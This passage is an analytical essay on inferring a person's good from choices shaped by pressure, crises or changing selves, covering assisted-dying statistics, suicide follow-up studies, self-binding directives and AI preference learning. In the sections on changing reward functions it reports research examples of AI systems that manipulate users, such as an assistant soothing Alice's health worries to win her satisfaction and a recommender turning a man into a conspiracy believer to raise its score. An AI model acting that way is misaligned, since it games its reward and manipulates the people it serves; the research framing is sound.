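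Even when being a burden on her daughter is her deciding reason for asking to die, the request can mean different things for her welfare. Feeling dependent and guilty may be part of what makes her life bad, in which case her request is evidence about her own good. She may instead want to free her daughter, even if dying is worse for her. Correcting her reasoning might not change this, because, as Fanciullo points out, a perfectly rational person might make the same sacrifice. Or she may be wrong about her daughter, who may want the time with her. A doctor can ask whether she would still want to die if paid carers did the work, and whether she has talked to her daughter about it. What the daughter says is useful but not conclusive, since exhausted relatives may deny that they are exhausted.

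External pressure in the ordinary sense rarely appears in the Canadian figures on assisted dying. Clinicians found 45 of the more than 22,000 requests that year ineligible because the request was not voluntary or resulted from external pressure. Such pressure may be rare, or assessors may rarely detect it. They may also stop an assessment once a person fails any one criterion, which could leave pressure unrecorded. Other people's views can discourage an assisted death too, and 55 people withdrew their requests at least partly because someone important to them did not support it.

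### Poverty and missing services

The Oregon health official Jeanne (2023) told the Irish parliament that the data did not support concerns that patients were uneducated or had financial worries. Most had at least some college education, and only 5 percent had reported concern about the cost of treatment. This is decent evidence that medical bills are not a common motive in Oregon. It is weaker evidence about poverty in general, because someone worried about the rent or her family's lost wages may not mention the cost of treatment.

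Among people in Canada who received an assisted death, 23.7 percent of those who were already close to death lived in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, compared with 28.3 percent of those who were not. The figure was 27.1 percent for everyone who died of natural causes. Health Canada infers that people who receive an assisted death don't come disproportionately from poorer areas. That seems right for people close to death. For those who might otherwise have lived for years, a better comparison would be with living people who have had similar illnesses for as long.

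In Ontario in 2023, by one measure, 28.4 percent of those who were not close to death lived in the most deprived areas, compared with 21.5 percent of those who were. This is only weak evidence of a difference, because the first group had just 116 people and the gap amounts to about eight of them. Long illness can also make people poor by preventing them from working. And all these figures describe neighbourhoods, so they don't show how much money any particular patient had.

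Clinicians reported that 410 of the 16,499 Canadians who died needed palliative care and did not receive it, though it was accessible to 374 of them. Only 14 definitely could not get it. Very few people lacked access to disability services they were known to need, but for 17 percent nobody knew whether they needed them. The Ontario committee noted that few of the people it looked at who were not close to death had been offered community services such as housing and income support. An Associated Press investigation carried by The Independent found doctors and nurses struggling with requests from people whose suffering might be eased by money, housing or company. These accounts show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The Ontario committee chose its cases to provoke discussion and says they are not representative.

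### A symptom or a reasonable response?

Some people see such a request as a symptom of the pressure. In BMJ's *Canada's Shortcut to Death* (2025), a physician who serves on the Ontario committee and treats marginalised patients raises serious concerns about poverty, housing insecurity and inadequate accommodation. Other advocates on the committee said that assisted dying should not be the solution to failures of policy. If a suitable flat would make Ms B want to live, her request is evidence that she needs the flat, and granting the request excuses everyone else from providing one.

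Others see the request as a reasonable response to circumstances the patient can't change. Some committee members said that policy failures should not exclude people from an assisted death, provided they had made reasonable attempts to get help. On this view, refusing Ms B would leave her in the same housing and take away the option she preferred.

Both sides can agree that Ms B ranked her options correctly. They disagree about which options to treat as fixed, which depends partly on the facts. Someone who has just joined a housing waiting list is in a different position from someone who has spent years trying everything available. It also depends on who is asking. A doctor may have no flat to offer, but a government that cites her request as proof that she is better off dead is relying on a housing shortage it could reduce.

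### Platforms that people would rather leave together

People can put pressure on one another without intending to. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments, with real incentives, that estimated how much TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students. The standard measure is what a person gains from using a platform while everyone else's use stays the same. By that measure the students benefited. But a popular platform can also harm people who stay off it, for instance by leaving them out. Counting this harm turned the estimated benefit into a loss. Active users preferred that the platform not exist and would pay for everyone to leave it, even though they individually kept using it.

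Both measures can be right. Suppose a student's life is worth 0 if the platform doesn't exist, −1 if everyone including her uses it, and −4 if she alone stays off it. She will join, and by the standard measure she gains 3 from the platform, although she would be better off by 1 if it didn't exist. Watching her for longer would not correct the mistake, because she never gets to choose a world without the platform.

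Opponents of assisted dying fear a similar effect. Where an assisted death is available, a dependent patient may feel she has to justify staying alive, which nobody would have asked of her before. Supporters can reply that a ban harms those who want an assisted death for their own sake. The students' choices show that people may choose an option freely and still wish that nobody had it, but they can't settle the dispute over assisted dying.

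### Being wrong about the options

An AI that learns a person's preferences from their behaviour has to assume which options they had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper, larger pack infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

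They assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. Better options are then likelier but not certain. In a simple version with two options, the probability that Ana stays at home is

e^(value of home) / (e^(value of home) + e^(value of dinner)).

Suppose an observer thinks Ana is equally likely to value dinner at 2 and home at 0, or the reverse. With both options open, she stays home with probability 0.12 if she prefers dinner and 0.88 if she prefers home, so seeing her stay home raises the observer's probability that she prefers home from 0.5 to 0.88. But if her partner had taken the car and she had no other way to get to dinner, she would have stayed home whatever she preferred, and the observer's probability should have stayed at 0.5. After five such Fridays, an observer who wrongly assumed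 she could have gone each time would be more than 99.99 percent sure that she prefers home, even though her staying home gave no evidence of her preference.

A threat has nearly the same effect. If she can go to dinner but the sulking would lower its value by 4, she stays in with probability 0.88 even if she prefers dinner, and 0.998 if she prefers home. An observer who knows about the sulking and sees her stay in should raise the probability that she prefers home only from 0.5 to 0.53.

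Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrates a route across a grid containing lava, and a robot that infers from her route how much she minds lava and long routes. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot does by her true values when it assumes the wrong set of available routes than when it assumes the right one. In the table, the "best option" is the best route among those she had and those the robot assumed she had.

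| The robot's mistake | Did she have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out options she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the typical mistake did no harm. In the first two rows, harmful and helpful mistakes cancel exactly on average, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If she would choose the same route from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. An individual mistake in either of those rows can still do harm.

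The worst errors occur in the last row, where the option she chose may be the worst of those the robot thinks she had. Suppose a woman leaves a violent home for a crowded shelter. An observer who doesn't know about the violence and wrongly assumes she could have rented a flat will conclude that she likes crowded shelters. An observer who knows about the violence but makes the same mistake about the flat will still learn that she prefers the shelter to her home.

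An option can also be missing because the person never thinks of it. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she overlooked one that avoided the lava. The robot assumed she had considered that route and rejected it, and the regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This advice is only partly right for people under pressure. Including the bad alternatives a person may have been escaping helps the observer, but he came to think that Ana preferred to stay at home because he included good alternatives she never had. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly drew the sets of options at random, whereas pressure removes good options systematically. They also propose that the robot check its assumptions with the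 person, which in Ana's case could mean asking whether she was able to come. But if her partner reads her messages, she may answer that she just felt like staying in.

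## Which self should count when the chooser's state will pass?

Suppose Ana's partner stops reading her messages, so she can say freely what she wants. She may still accept a dinner invitation on Monday and refuse it at six on Friday, and anyone who wants to benefit her has to decide how much each answer counts. The decision matters even more when someone in a crisis wants something irreversible.

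### How a passing state changes a choice

The economist George Loewenstein argues that people in a "cold" state, who are not thirsty, frightened or craving anything, underestimate how much such feelings would change what they want. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* describes a study by Sayette and colleagues in which smokers without a craving underestimated how much they would value a cigarette during a craving. Other researchers have found similar gaps in studies of thirst, embarrassing public performances and heroin addiction.

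People in a hot state make a different mistake. According to *The Behavioral Factors That Influence Person-Centered Social Care*, they tend to overestimate how well they can control their own behaviour. Ana could make the first mistake on Monday and this one on Friday.

The cold self may not always choose better. *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach* links hunger, a typical hot state, with more advantageous decisions. A person in severe pain also knows how bad it is, which she may underestimate when she is comfortable, so her comfortable self is not obviously the better judge of how much relief is worth.

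### Acute suicidal crises

The most serious passing state is an acute suicidal crisis. Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015), in *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, studied 2,274 people whom Japanese emergency services treated after an attempt. Suicidal thoughts had begun the same day in 59.7 percent of them and more than a week before in 18.6 percent. Deisenhammer and Ing (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, report that nearly half of 82 patients put the time between their first current thought of suicide and the attempt at ten minutes or less. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found a median of 30 minutes among patients in India, with the middle half between 5 minutes and two hours. Harvard's Means Matter, in *When?*, cites a study of the time between the decision and the attempt,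 in which 24 percent said it was less than five minutes and another 47 percent said it was an hour or less.

These figures show how quickly a crisis can lead to an attempt, not how long the crisis would have lasted. They also rely on the memories of people who had just been in great distress. A crisis that began on the day of the attempt was often not the person's first, since 62 percent of the same-day group in Japan had attempted suicide before. Someone who is calm on most days may therefore still be in danger repeatedly.

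Follow-up studies are better evidence of what happens after a crisis. Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues (2022), in *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt*, pooled 41 studies of people who had survived an attempt. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014), in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, reviewed 177 papers on people who had sought medical care after harming themselves, whether or not they had meant to die. The reviews' different populations probably explain some of the difference between the two sets of figures.

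| Later died by suicide | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a suicide attempt | 2.8% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| After treatment for self-harm | 1.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

The ten-year figures are uncertain, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 5.2 to 10.4 percent and 3.1 to 5.6 percent. Individual long-term studies have found rates from 2 to 13 percent, according to Niwhede, Berge and colleagues (2025) in *Substance Use Problems and Death of Despair*. By either pooled estimate, more than nine in ten survivors had not died by suicide ten years later. Their risk of suicide was still roughly 30 to 40 times that of the general population, according to *Risk of suicide after suicide attempt according to coexisting psychiatric disorder*.

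The low proportion who die by suicide suggests that the ranking people act on in a crisis usually doesn't last, but it doesn't show that all the others are glad to be alive. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell estimate that 16.3 percent harm themselves again within a year. Asking survivors would give more direct evidence, and *Exploration-Exploitation and Suicidal Behavior in Borderline Personality Disorder and Depression* reports that they usually come to regret the attempt.

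But studies of survivors leave out people who died at their first attempt, and these people may have had a more settled wish to die. Nicolau-Subires, Irigoyen-Otiñano and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Factors for First-Attempt Suicide Fatalities*, examined 117 suicides in a Spanish registry and found that 38 people, or 32.5 percent, had died at their first recorded attempt, though some may have made earlier attempts that the registry missed. Deisenhammer and Ing found stronger intent in patients whose crises had developed more slowly, so we can't assume that everyone who dies by suicide would have felt as the typical survivor does.

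Researchers also lose touch with survivors. In *Risk of re-attempts and suicide death after a suicide attempt*, 15 of 1,241 people later died by suicide, and 13 of those 15 had not completed the telephone follow-up. A survey of only those who completed it would have understated the group's suicide risk. Niwhede and colleagues followed only about half of the patients admitted after an attempt, mainly because the research team did not work at weekends, though a comparison with some weekend patients found no significant difference in suicides. *The risk of death after hospitalisation following intentional self‐poisoning* used official causes of death to count 644 suicides among 48,951 Australians, but some of the 559 deaths from other external causes may also have been suicides. The evidence is also mostly from Europe, which supplied 79 percent of the papers in the self-harm review, while Africa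 supplied none.

### Whose ranking counts?

Two invented cases help compare the possible answers. Tom is in a suicidal crisis on Tuesday night. A friend stays with him and helps him get care, and by Friday he is glad to be alive. Mira, a keen runner, used to say life would not be worth living if she lost the use of her legs. Three years after a spinal injury, she enjoys her life and thinks she was wrong.

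One answer is that the present self counts. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a theory on which a person's reasons for acting depend on what she wants now. Present wants are a poor guide to Tom's welfare, because how well the next forty years would go for him can't depend on how he ranks things on one Tuesday night. They give the right answer about Mira today, but would have given the opposite answer the day before her accident. The case for letting the present self decide is stronger than the case for trusting its judgment about welfare, because it is the only self who can take part in the decision.

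A person's later view shouldn't count more just because it comes later. Favouring the later self would support Tom's view on Friday and Mira's view now, but only because their clearer judgement happened to come second. If Tom were well today and about to enter a crisis, his later self would be in despair. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He asks his wife to hold him to the plan even if he changes his mind when he is older. He thinks his later self would have lost his ideals, not gained wisdom. We can't tell whether he is right just from which view comes last.

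For Tom, the calm and informed self seems the natural one to count. If he thinks on Tuesday that nobody would miss him, he is wrong, and on Friday he can see that. But Mira was calm before her injury, and she could have read everything about spinal injuries. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach a person what no description could and also change what she cares about, as becoming a parent may. If losing the use of her legs was such an experience, more information beforehand could not have given Mira her present point of view.

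Other people have similar trouble imagining such lives. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* reports that people who make decisions for patients systematically rate the patients' quality of life lower than the patients do. This is some reason to trust Mira's present view over her earlier one, though patients may also rate their lives higher because they have lowered their standards.

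Duration is a poor test of which self is right, though counting the longest-lasting self would also protect Tom, whose crisis is short. If Mira was 50 when she was injured, she may have held her old view for decades, and it would outweigh the view she formed over three years of living with the injury. A ten-year depression would likewise outweigh a recent recovery.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes combining the values of a person's different selves in a weighted average. For Ana, if w is the weight on her Monday self, this would be

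value of an option = w × its value on Monday + (1 − w) × its value on Friday.

Suppose dinner is worth 6 to her on Monday and 1 on Friday, while home is worth 3 on Monday and 4 on Friday. With equal weights, both options average 3.5, so the slightest change in the weights makes one better than the other. The result also depends on the scale. If her feelings on Friday are twice as strong as these numbers imply, dinner averages 4 and home 5.5. An observer can't tell from her choices which scale is correct.

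The same problem affects Tom. One terrible night could outweigh years of mild contentment if we weight his despair by its intensity, but it will hardly matter if we weight it by its length. For Mira, giving any weight to her former self means that a view she has abandoned still counts against her present life. Pettigrew's method helps by making these decisions explicit, but it does not settle them.

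All five answers depend on when a person held a view, how long it lasted or what state she was in. It seems more useful to ask why the view changed. Tom's crisis gave him false beliefs and made him unable to imagine feeling better, while Mira learned what her life was like by living it. But a person may come out of a crisis with no false beliefs to correct and still weigh suffering differently than before. In that case, the observer does have to choose between two sets of values.

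### When the intervention produces the approval

Later approval is weak evidence that an intervention helped someone if the intervention would have made her approve whether or not it helped. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her worries, and she eats badly but feels satisfied.

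Alice's satisfaction should not reassure anyone, because the soothing could have produced it even if the change in her diet was bad for her. Suppose that without the soothing she would approve of the change with probability 0.9 if it was good for her and 0.3 if it was bad. Her approval would then have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the soothing raises the second probability to 0.85, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and her approval is almost no evidence that the change was good for her.

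Tom's approval on Friday faces the same objection, since the people who helped him also helped to change his mind. It would be better evidence if people whose crises passed without that help mostly said the same, or if he still approved years later, when nobody was trying to persuade him. It also matters whether his helpers changed his mind by showing him that a belief was false or by making him too dependent on his doctors to disagree with them.

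Nobody set out to win Mira's approval, and her contentment is good evidence about how her life is going now, but it is not evidence that the injury was good for her. If a careless driver had caused the injury, he could not defend himself by pointing out that she had adapted.

### Self-binding directives

Some people settle in advance which of their selves should count. In a self-binding directive, someone with a mental illness consents ahead of time to admission or treatment that she expects to refuse during a future crisis. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she signs the directive with a member of her treatment team and cannot revoke it in the circumstances she wrote it for. Dutch law has provided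 for these directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a British survey of 932 people with the condition, which typically occurs in separate episodes. Of the respondents, 77 percent thought a self-binding directive was a good idea, 13 percent were ambivalent and 10 percent were against it. The researchers analysed written reasons from 463 supporters, 89 percent of whom said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40 percent said their thinking during illness was valid, and about half raised practical concerns about writing or carrying out a directive.

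Only 5.6 percent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, so the 77 percent may not hold for everyone with bipolar disorder. Respondents also read, as part of the question, that some people think such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged them to agree. More basically, most respondents were probably fairly well when they answered, so the survey mainly shows what people want when they are making the binding choice. They might answer differently during an episode.

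Still, these respondents knew more about their other state than Mira did before her injury. Among those who gave reasons, 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 percent had been detained. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained (36 percent compared with 25 percent), so their support did not simply come from never having faced compulsory treatment. The empathy gap may still lead someone to underestimate how frightening forced treatment will feel. But a directive based on several past episodes is likely to be much better informed than one about a kind of life the person has never lived.

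Even a well-informed directive may lack the authority to override a later refusal. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that doctors would usually have to enforce such contracts while the patient was probably still legally competent. On Groll's account, doctors would then have to respect her refusal, whatever she had signed. Gergel and colleagues treat loss of capacity as the main safeguard, but supporters want treatment to start before an episode does its damage, when the patient may still have capacity. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further, rejecting the notion of impaired decision-making capacity and calling for an end to involuntary treatment. Supporters reply that refusing to honour a directive also overrides the person who wrote it.

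### Reward functions that change

Alice's request to her assistant is a self-binding directive for a machine, and it is hard to say what the machine should do when she tries to revoke it. To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that chooses one action after another to collect reward. The usual model has one fixed reward function. Theirs, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

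- the states s that the world can be in;
- the person's possible cognitive states θ, which include any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she judges what the system does;
- the system's possible actions a;
- the probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that an action leads to a given new state of the world and of the person; and
- for each θ, a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores a step as the person would score it in that cognitive state.

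Because T covers θ as well as s, the system can change the person who is judging it. Designers therefore have to decide which version of her should judge it.

In one example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates being shown more at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system makes three choices.

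| Who scores each step | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| The man as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| The man as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| The man as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

If the man scores each step by his views at the time, the system gets a higher score by making him a believer, because his two later approvals outweigh his first objection. With more steps, the version of him that lasts longest accounts for more of the total. If he scores every step by his views at the end, influencing him raises the score even when there is only one step, because his original objection never counts.

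Letting the man's initial self decide would protect him here, but it would also keep him a believer if he had started as one. This approach also doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. A system that serves this initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he starts.

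They consider five other objectives, and all of them have flaws.

| Which evaluation the system uses | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on that path, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Her evaluation at each step, with any influence on her evaluations forbidden | It often has to do nothing |
| Her current evaluation, looking only one step ahead | It misses later harm, as when clickbait pleases readers now and disappoints them afterwards |
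| One that the designers consider correct | They have to know which one that is |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the system's conduct at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only conduct that qualifies |

The mathematics alone can't show which influence is unwanted. Carroll and colleagues keep the structure of the conspiracy example but make the system a personal trainer. A tired user doesn't want it to nudge him into exercising, but he is glad of the nudges once he has more energy. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, but their reason must be something the model leaves out, such as whether exercise is good for the user.

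If the evaluations Tom could have include the one from Tuesday night, and that one rates getting him help as worse than doing nothing, a system following the most cautious objective may not get him help. Designers could, with good reason, leave the Tuesday evaluation out, but they would then be making the kind of judgement about his selves that the objective was meant to spare them. People manage to help friends whose preferences change without having a theory of how to do it, and Carroll and colleagues still think AI systems might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

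Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, apply this work to people who form lasting attachments to AI companions. They expect companions that remember a user and adapt to her to shape her preferences more than a single conversation would, and they note that researchers have done surprisingly little to measure such effects. They propose judging these relationships partly by whether they support basic psychological needs, which gives an observer something to check besides the user's approval. If a companion has left her without friends, for example, that counts against it even if she says she no longer misses them. This test helps less when her needs conflict, as when she badly needs company tonight and the companion is the reason she has stopped looking for it elsewhere.

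## Can inverse reinforcement learning separate what a person values from what impairs their choices?

In the conspiracy theory and personal trainer examples, the researchers wrote each person's reward function themselves. An AI system that serves Ana has to work hers out from what she does. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Economists had developed a closely related method in the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

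Drivers mostly take the routes they want, whereas Ana's refusals may reflect what she wants or what stops her from pursuing it. A system that only had to imitate her could ignore this difference and refuse as often as she does. But a system meant to find out what she wants has to get her reward function right. Skalse and Abate (2024) draw this distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

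### How the inference works

IRL uses the Markov decision process that Carroll and colleagues extended, except that Ana now chooses the actions. A state s might be "invited, tired, partner at home", and an action a might be accepting or declining. Her reward function r(s, a) scores each action in each state by how much she wants it. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less she cares about a reward for each step she has to wait.

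Her policy, π(a | s), is the probability that she takes each action in each state. The observer sees the policy, or a sample of it, and tries to recover the reward function.

Because actions have consequences, the observer also has to consider what happens later. The full value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the state it leads to).

Suppose dinner has a reward of −1 for Ana tonight because she is tired, but leaves her next week with a friendship worth 5. If γ is 0.9, the dinner is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5.

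The observer also needs a behavioural model, which links these values to what she does. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, here with a term σ for the amount of noise in her choices:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / [the sum of exp(Q(s, a′)/σ) over all available actions a′].

If σ is close to 0, she almost always picks the best action, and if it is very large, she picks almost at random. An IRL algorithm typically searches for the reward function that makes her choices most probable.

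Economists and computer scientists use the same formula but interpret the noise differently, as Rawat and Rust explain. Economists assume that Ana always picks what is best by her own standards, and that her choices look random only because she knows things the observer doesn't, such as whether she has a migraine. In IRL, the randomness is part of how she chooses. Suppose she accepts 70 percent of similar invitations. On the economists' interpretation, she was right to stay at home the other 30 percent of the time. If the randomness comes from slips and wavering, she should have gone every time. The observer would estimate the same average value for the outings either way, but an assistant that always accepted for her would harm her under the first interpretation and help her under the second.

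### Indifference or randomness

The formula depends only on the ratio of the difference in value to the noise, σ. If Ana values the cinema 0.4 more than a walk and σ is 1, she picks the cinema 60 percent of the time. If she values it 4 more and σ is 10, she also picks it 60 percent of the time. Her choices therefore look the same whether her preference is weak or ten times as strong with ten times the noise. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, makes the same point about rescaling reward and noise together.

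For some purposes this doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who is wrong only about the noise still ranks all of a person's possible policies correctly. In the example, the observer learns that Ana prefers the cinema but not how much she would lose by missing it.

In depression, however, it matters how much a person loses by choosing badly. Someone who has lost interest in things may value all her options about equally, while someone who can't concentrate may care a great deal and choose badly. Both will make nearly random choices. An assistant that assumes a normal amount of noise in their choices will infer that neither woman has much to gain from its help, but it may be badly wrong about the one who can't concentrate.

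### Thirty percent of outings

Now suppose that Ana accepts 30 percent of the outings her friends propose, and that these outings are all much alike. Let v be the net value of an outing compared with staying at home, and K her acceptance bias. Measuring both in units of noise,

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + K))).

This equals 0.30 when v + K is the logarithm of 0.30/0.70, about −0.85. If the observer assumes that K is 0, then v is −0.85 and the outings are bad for her. If K is −1.69, then v is +0.85 and they are good for her. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. A thousand more invitations of the same kind would help the observer estimate the sum more precisely, but not how much of it is v and how much is K.

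The observer can learn more from invitations that vary. Valton and colleagues used the same approach to estimate K in the apple game. Suppose the observer can score how rewarding and how tiring each outing is.

| Reward | Effort | Ana accepts | v + K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30% | −0.85 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 16% | −1.69 |

Each extra unit of reward adds 0.85, and each extra unit of effort subtracts 0.85. If these effects are the same all the way down to zero, the observer can work backwards from the first row to find that v + K would be −1.69 for an outing with neither reward nor effort. Such an outing has a v of 0, so K must be −1.69. In the first row, reward and effort together contribute 2 × 0.85 − 0.85 = +0.85.

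The observer now knows the size of K, but not whether it reflects what Ana values or what impairs her. If getting dressed and leaving the house exhausts her, wherever she is going, then K is a real burden that the effort score left out, the typical outing is worth −0.85 to her, and she is right to refuse most outings. But if she refuses because her depression makes her believe she will fail at whatever she tries, then K is an impairment, the typical outing is worth +0.85 to her, and she is missing 70 percent of the evenings that would do her good.

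K may also be only partly a real cost. If a fraction f of it is real, the outing is worth 0.85 − 1.69f, which is positive when f is below about one half and negative above that. An assistant that maximised her estimated reward would accept all these invitations if it estimated f at 0.45 and decline them all if it estimated f at 0.55. Her record of acceptances and refusals fits both estimates equally well.

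### Any reward function fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is completely general. The paper describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, with its biases and errors. It assumes that the observer already knows her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help. A pair is compatible with her policy if p(R) = π.

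In the central proof, R is any reward function and p is the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so R is compatible with her behaviour. If Ana's planner could be anything, her behaviour on Fridays would be compatible with wanting company, solitude or anything else.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three particularly simple pairs, which they call degenerate.

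| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and produces her actual behaviour | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |

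These pairs look like a logician's joke, but the one in the middle row is close to the view that choice defines welfare.

Other kinds of ambiguity in IRL are less serious. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change which actions are best. If the person always chooses optimally, an observer can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity by watching her in many different environments. This doesn't work if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, because for any reward function there is a planner that explains her choices in every environment.

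An assistant might hope to limit the damage by choosing a cautious policy that does fairly well whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that it can't do very well. Regret is the difference between the reward she could have had and the reward she gets. Let V be the total reward that the assistant's policy would earn under some reward function R. If her true reward function is R, the regret is

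(highest possible total under R) − V.

If it is the exact reverse, −R, the regret is

V − (lowest possible total under R).

The reward functions R and −R both fit Ana's behaviour. The assistant's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the difference between the best and worst possible totals, so at least one of them must be half that difference or more. This is true of the R with the largest difference, so whatever the assistant does, its regret could be at least half the worst regret possible. For example, if dinner is worth 1 to Ana and home −1, or the reverse, an assistant that always accepts dinner invitations has a regret of either 0 or 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less.

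### Simplicity and the reversed reward

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here, even to rule out a planner that ignores all rewards. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces Ana's behaviour, so no program for a compatible pair can be much simpler than a program for her behaviour. But a few extra lines, such as "give a reward of 1 if this is what she would do", turn a program for her behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs, so these are always among the simplest. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't change this.

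Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person will be considerably more complex, because it has to specify which of her departures from perfect rationality are biases, and how large they are. It would have to include details like those from one experiment they mention, in which thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

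This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it only as a conjecture. Even a long sensible account could be the shortest way to produce behaviour as complicated as a human's. If Ana's brain represents what she wants separately from how she pursues it, the shortest program for her behaviour might also keep the two separate. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they would have to contain it.

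Even so, simplicity could not rule out the reverse of the sensible account. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and the pair (−p, −R) predicts exactly the same behaviour as (p, R). Suppose the sensible account is that Ana loves her friends and usually does what she wants, but depression makes her refuse too many invitations. In the reversed account, she hates her friends and usually does the opposite of what she wants, but depression helps her avoid them by making her refuse some invitations. The programs for the two accounts differ by a couple of minus signs, and which is shorter may depend on whether the programming language makes it easier to maximise or to minimise.

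### Normative assumptions

People still judge one another's wants and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Two examples are that people usually enjoy their friends' company and that someone who expects to fail at everything is probably wrong. An observer can't derive these assumptions from behaviour, because accounts that disagree about them predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is.

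But people don't share all their normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also mention Slovic and Tversky's work on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So two psychiatrists might divide K differently, and Ana might divide it differently on Monday and on Friday.

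The theorem applies to an unusually ignorant observer, who sees only behaviour and is willing to consider any planner. Nobody who knows Ana would seriously think that she wants nothing, or that everything she does is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. They see "no reason for despair", and hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

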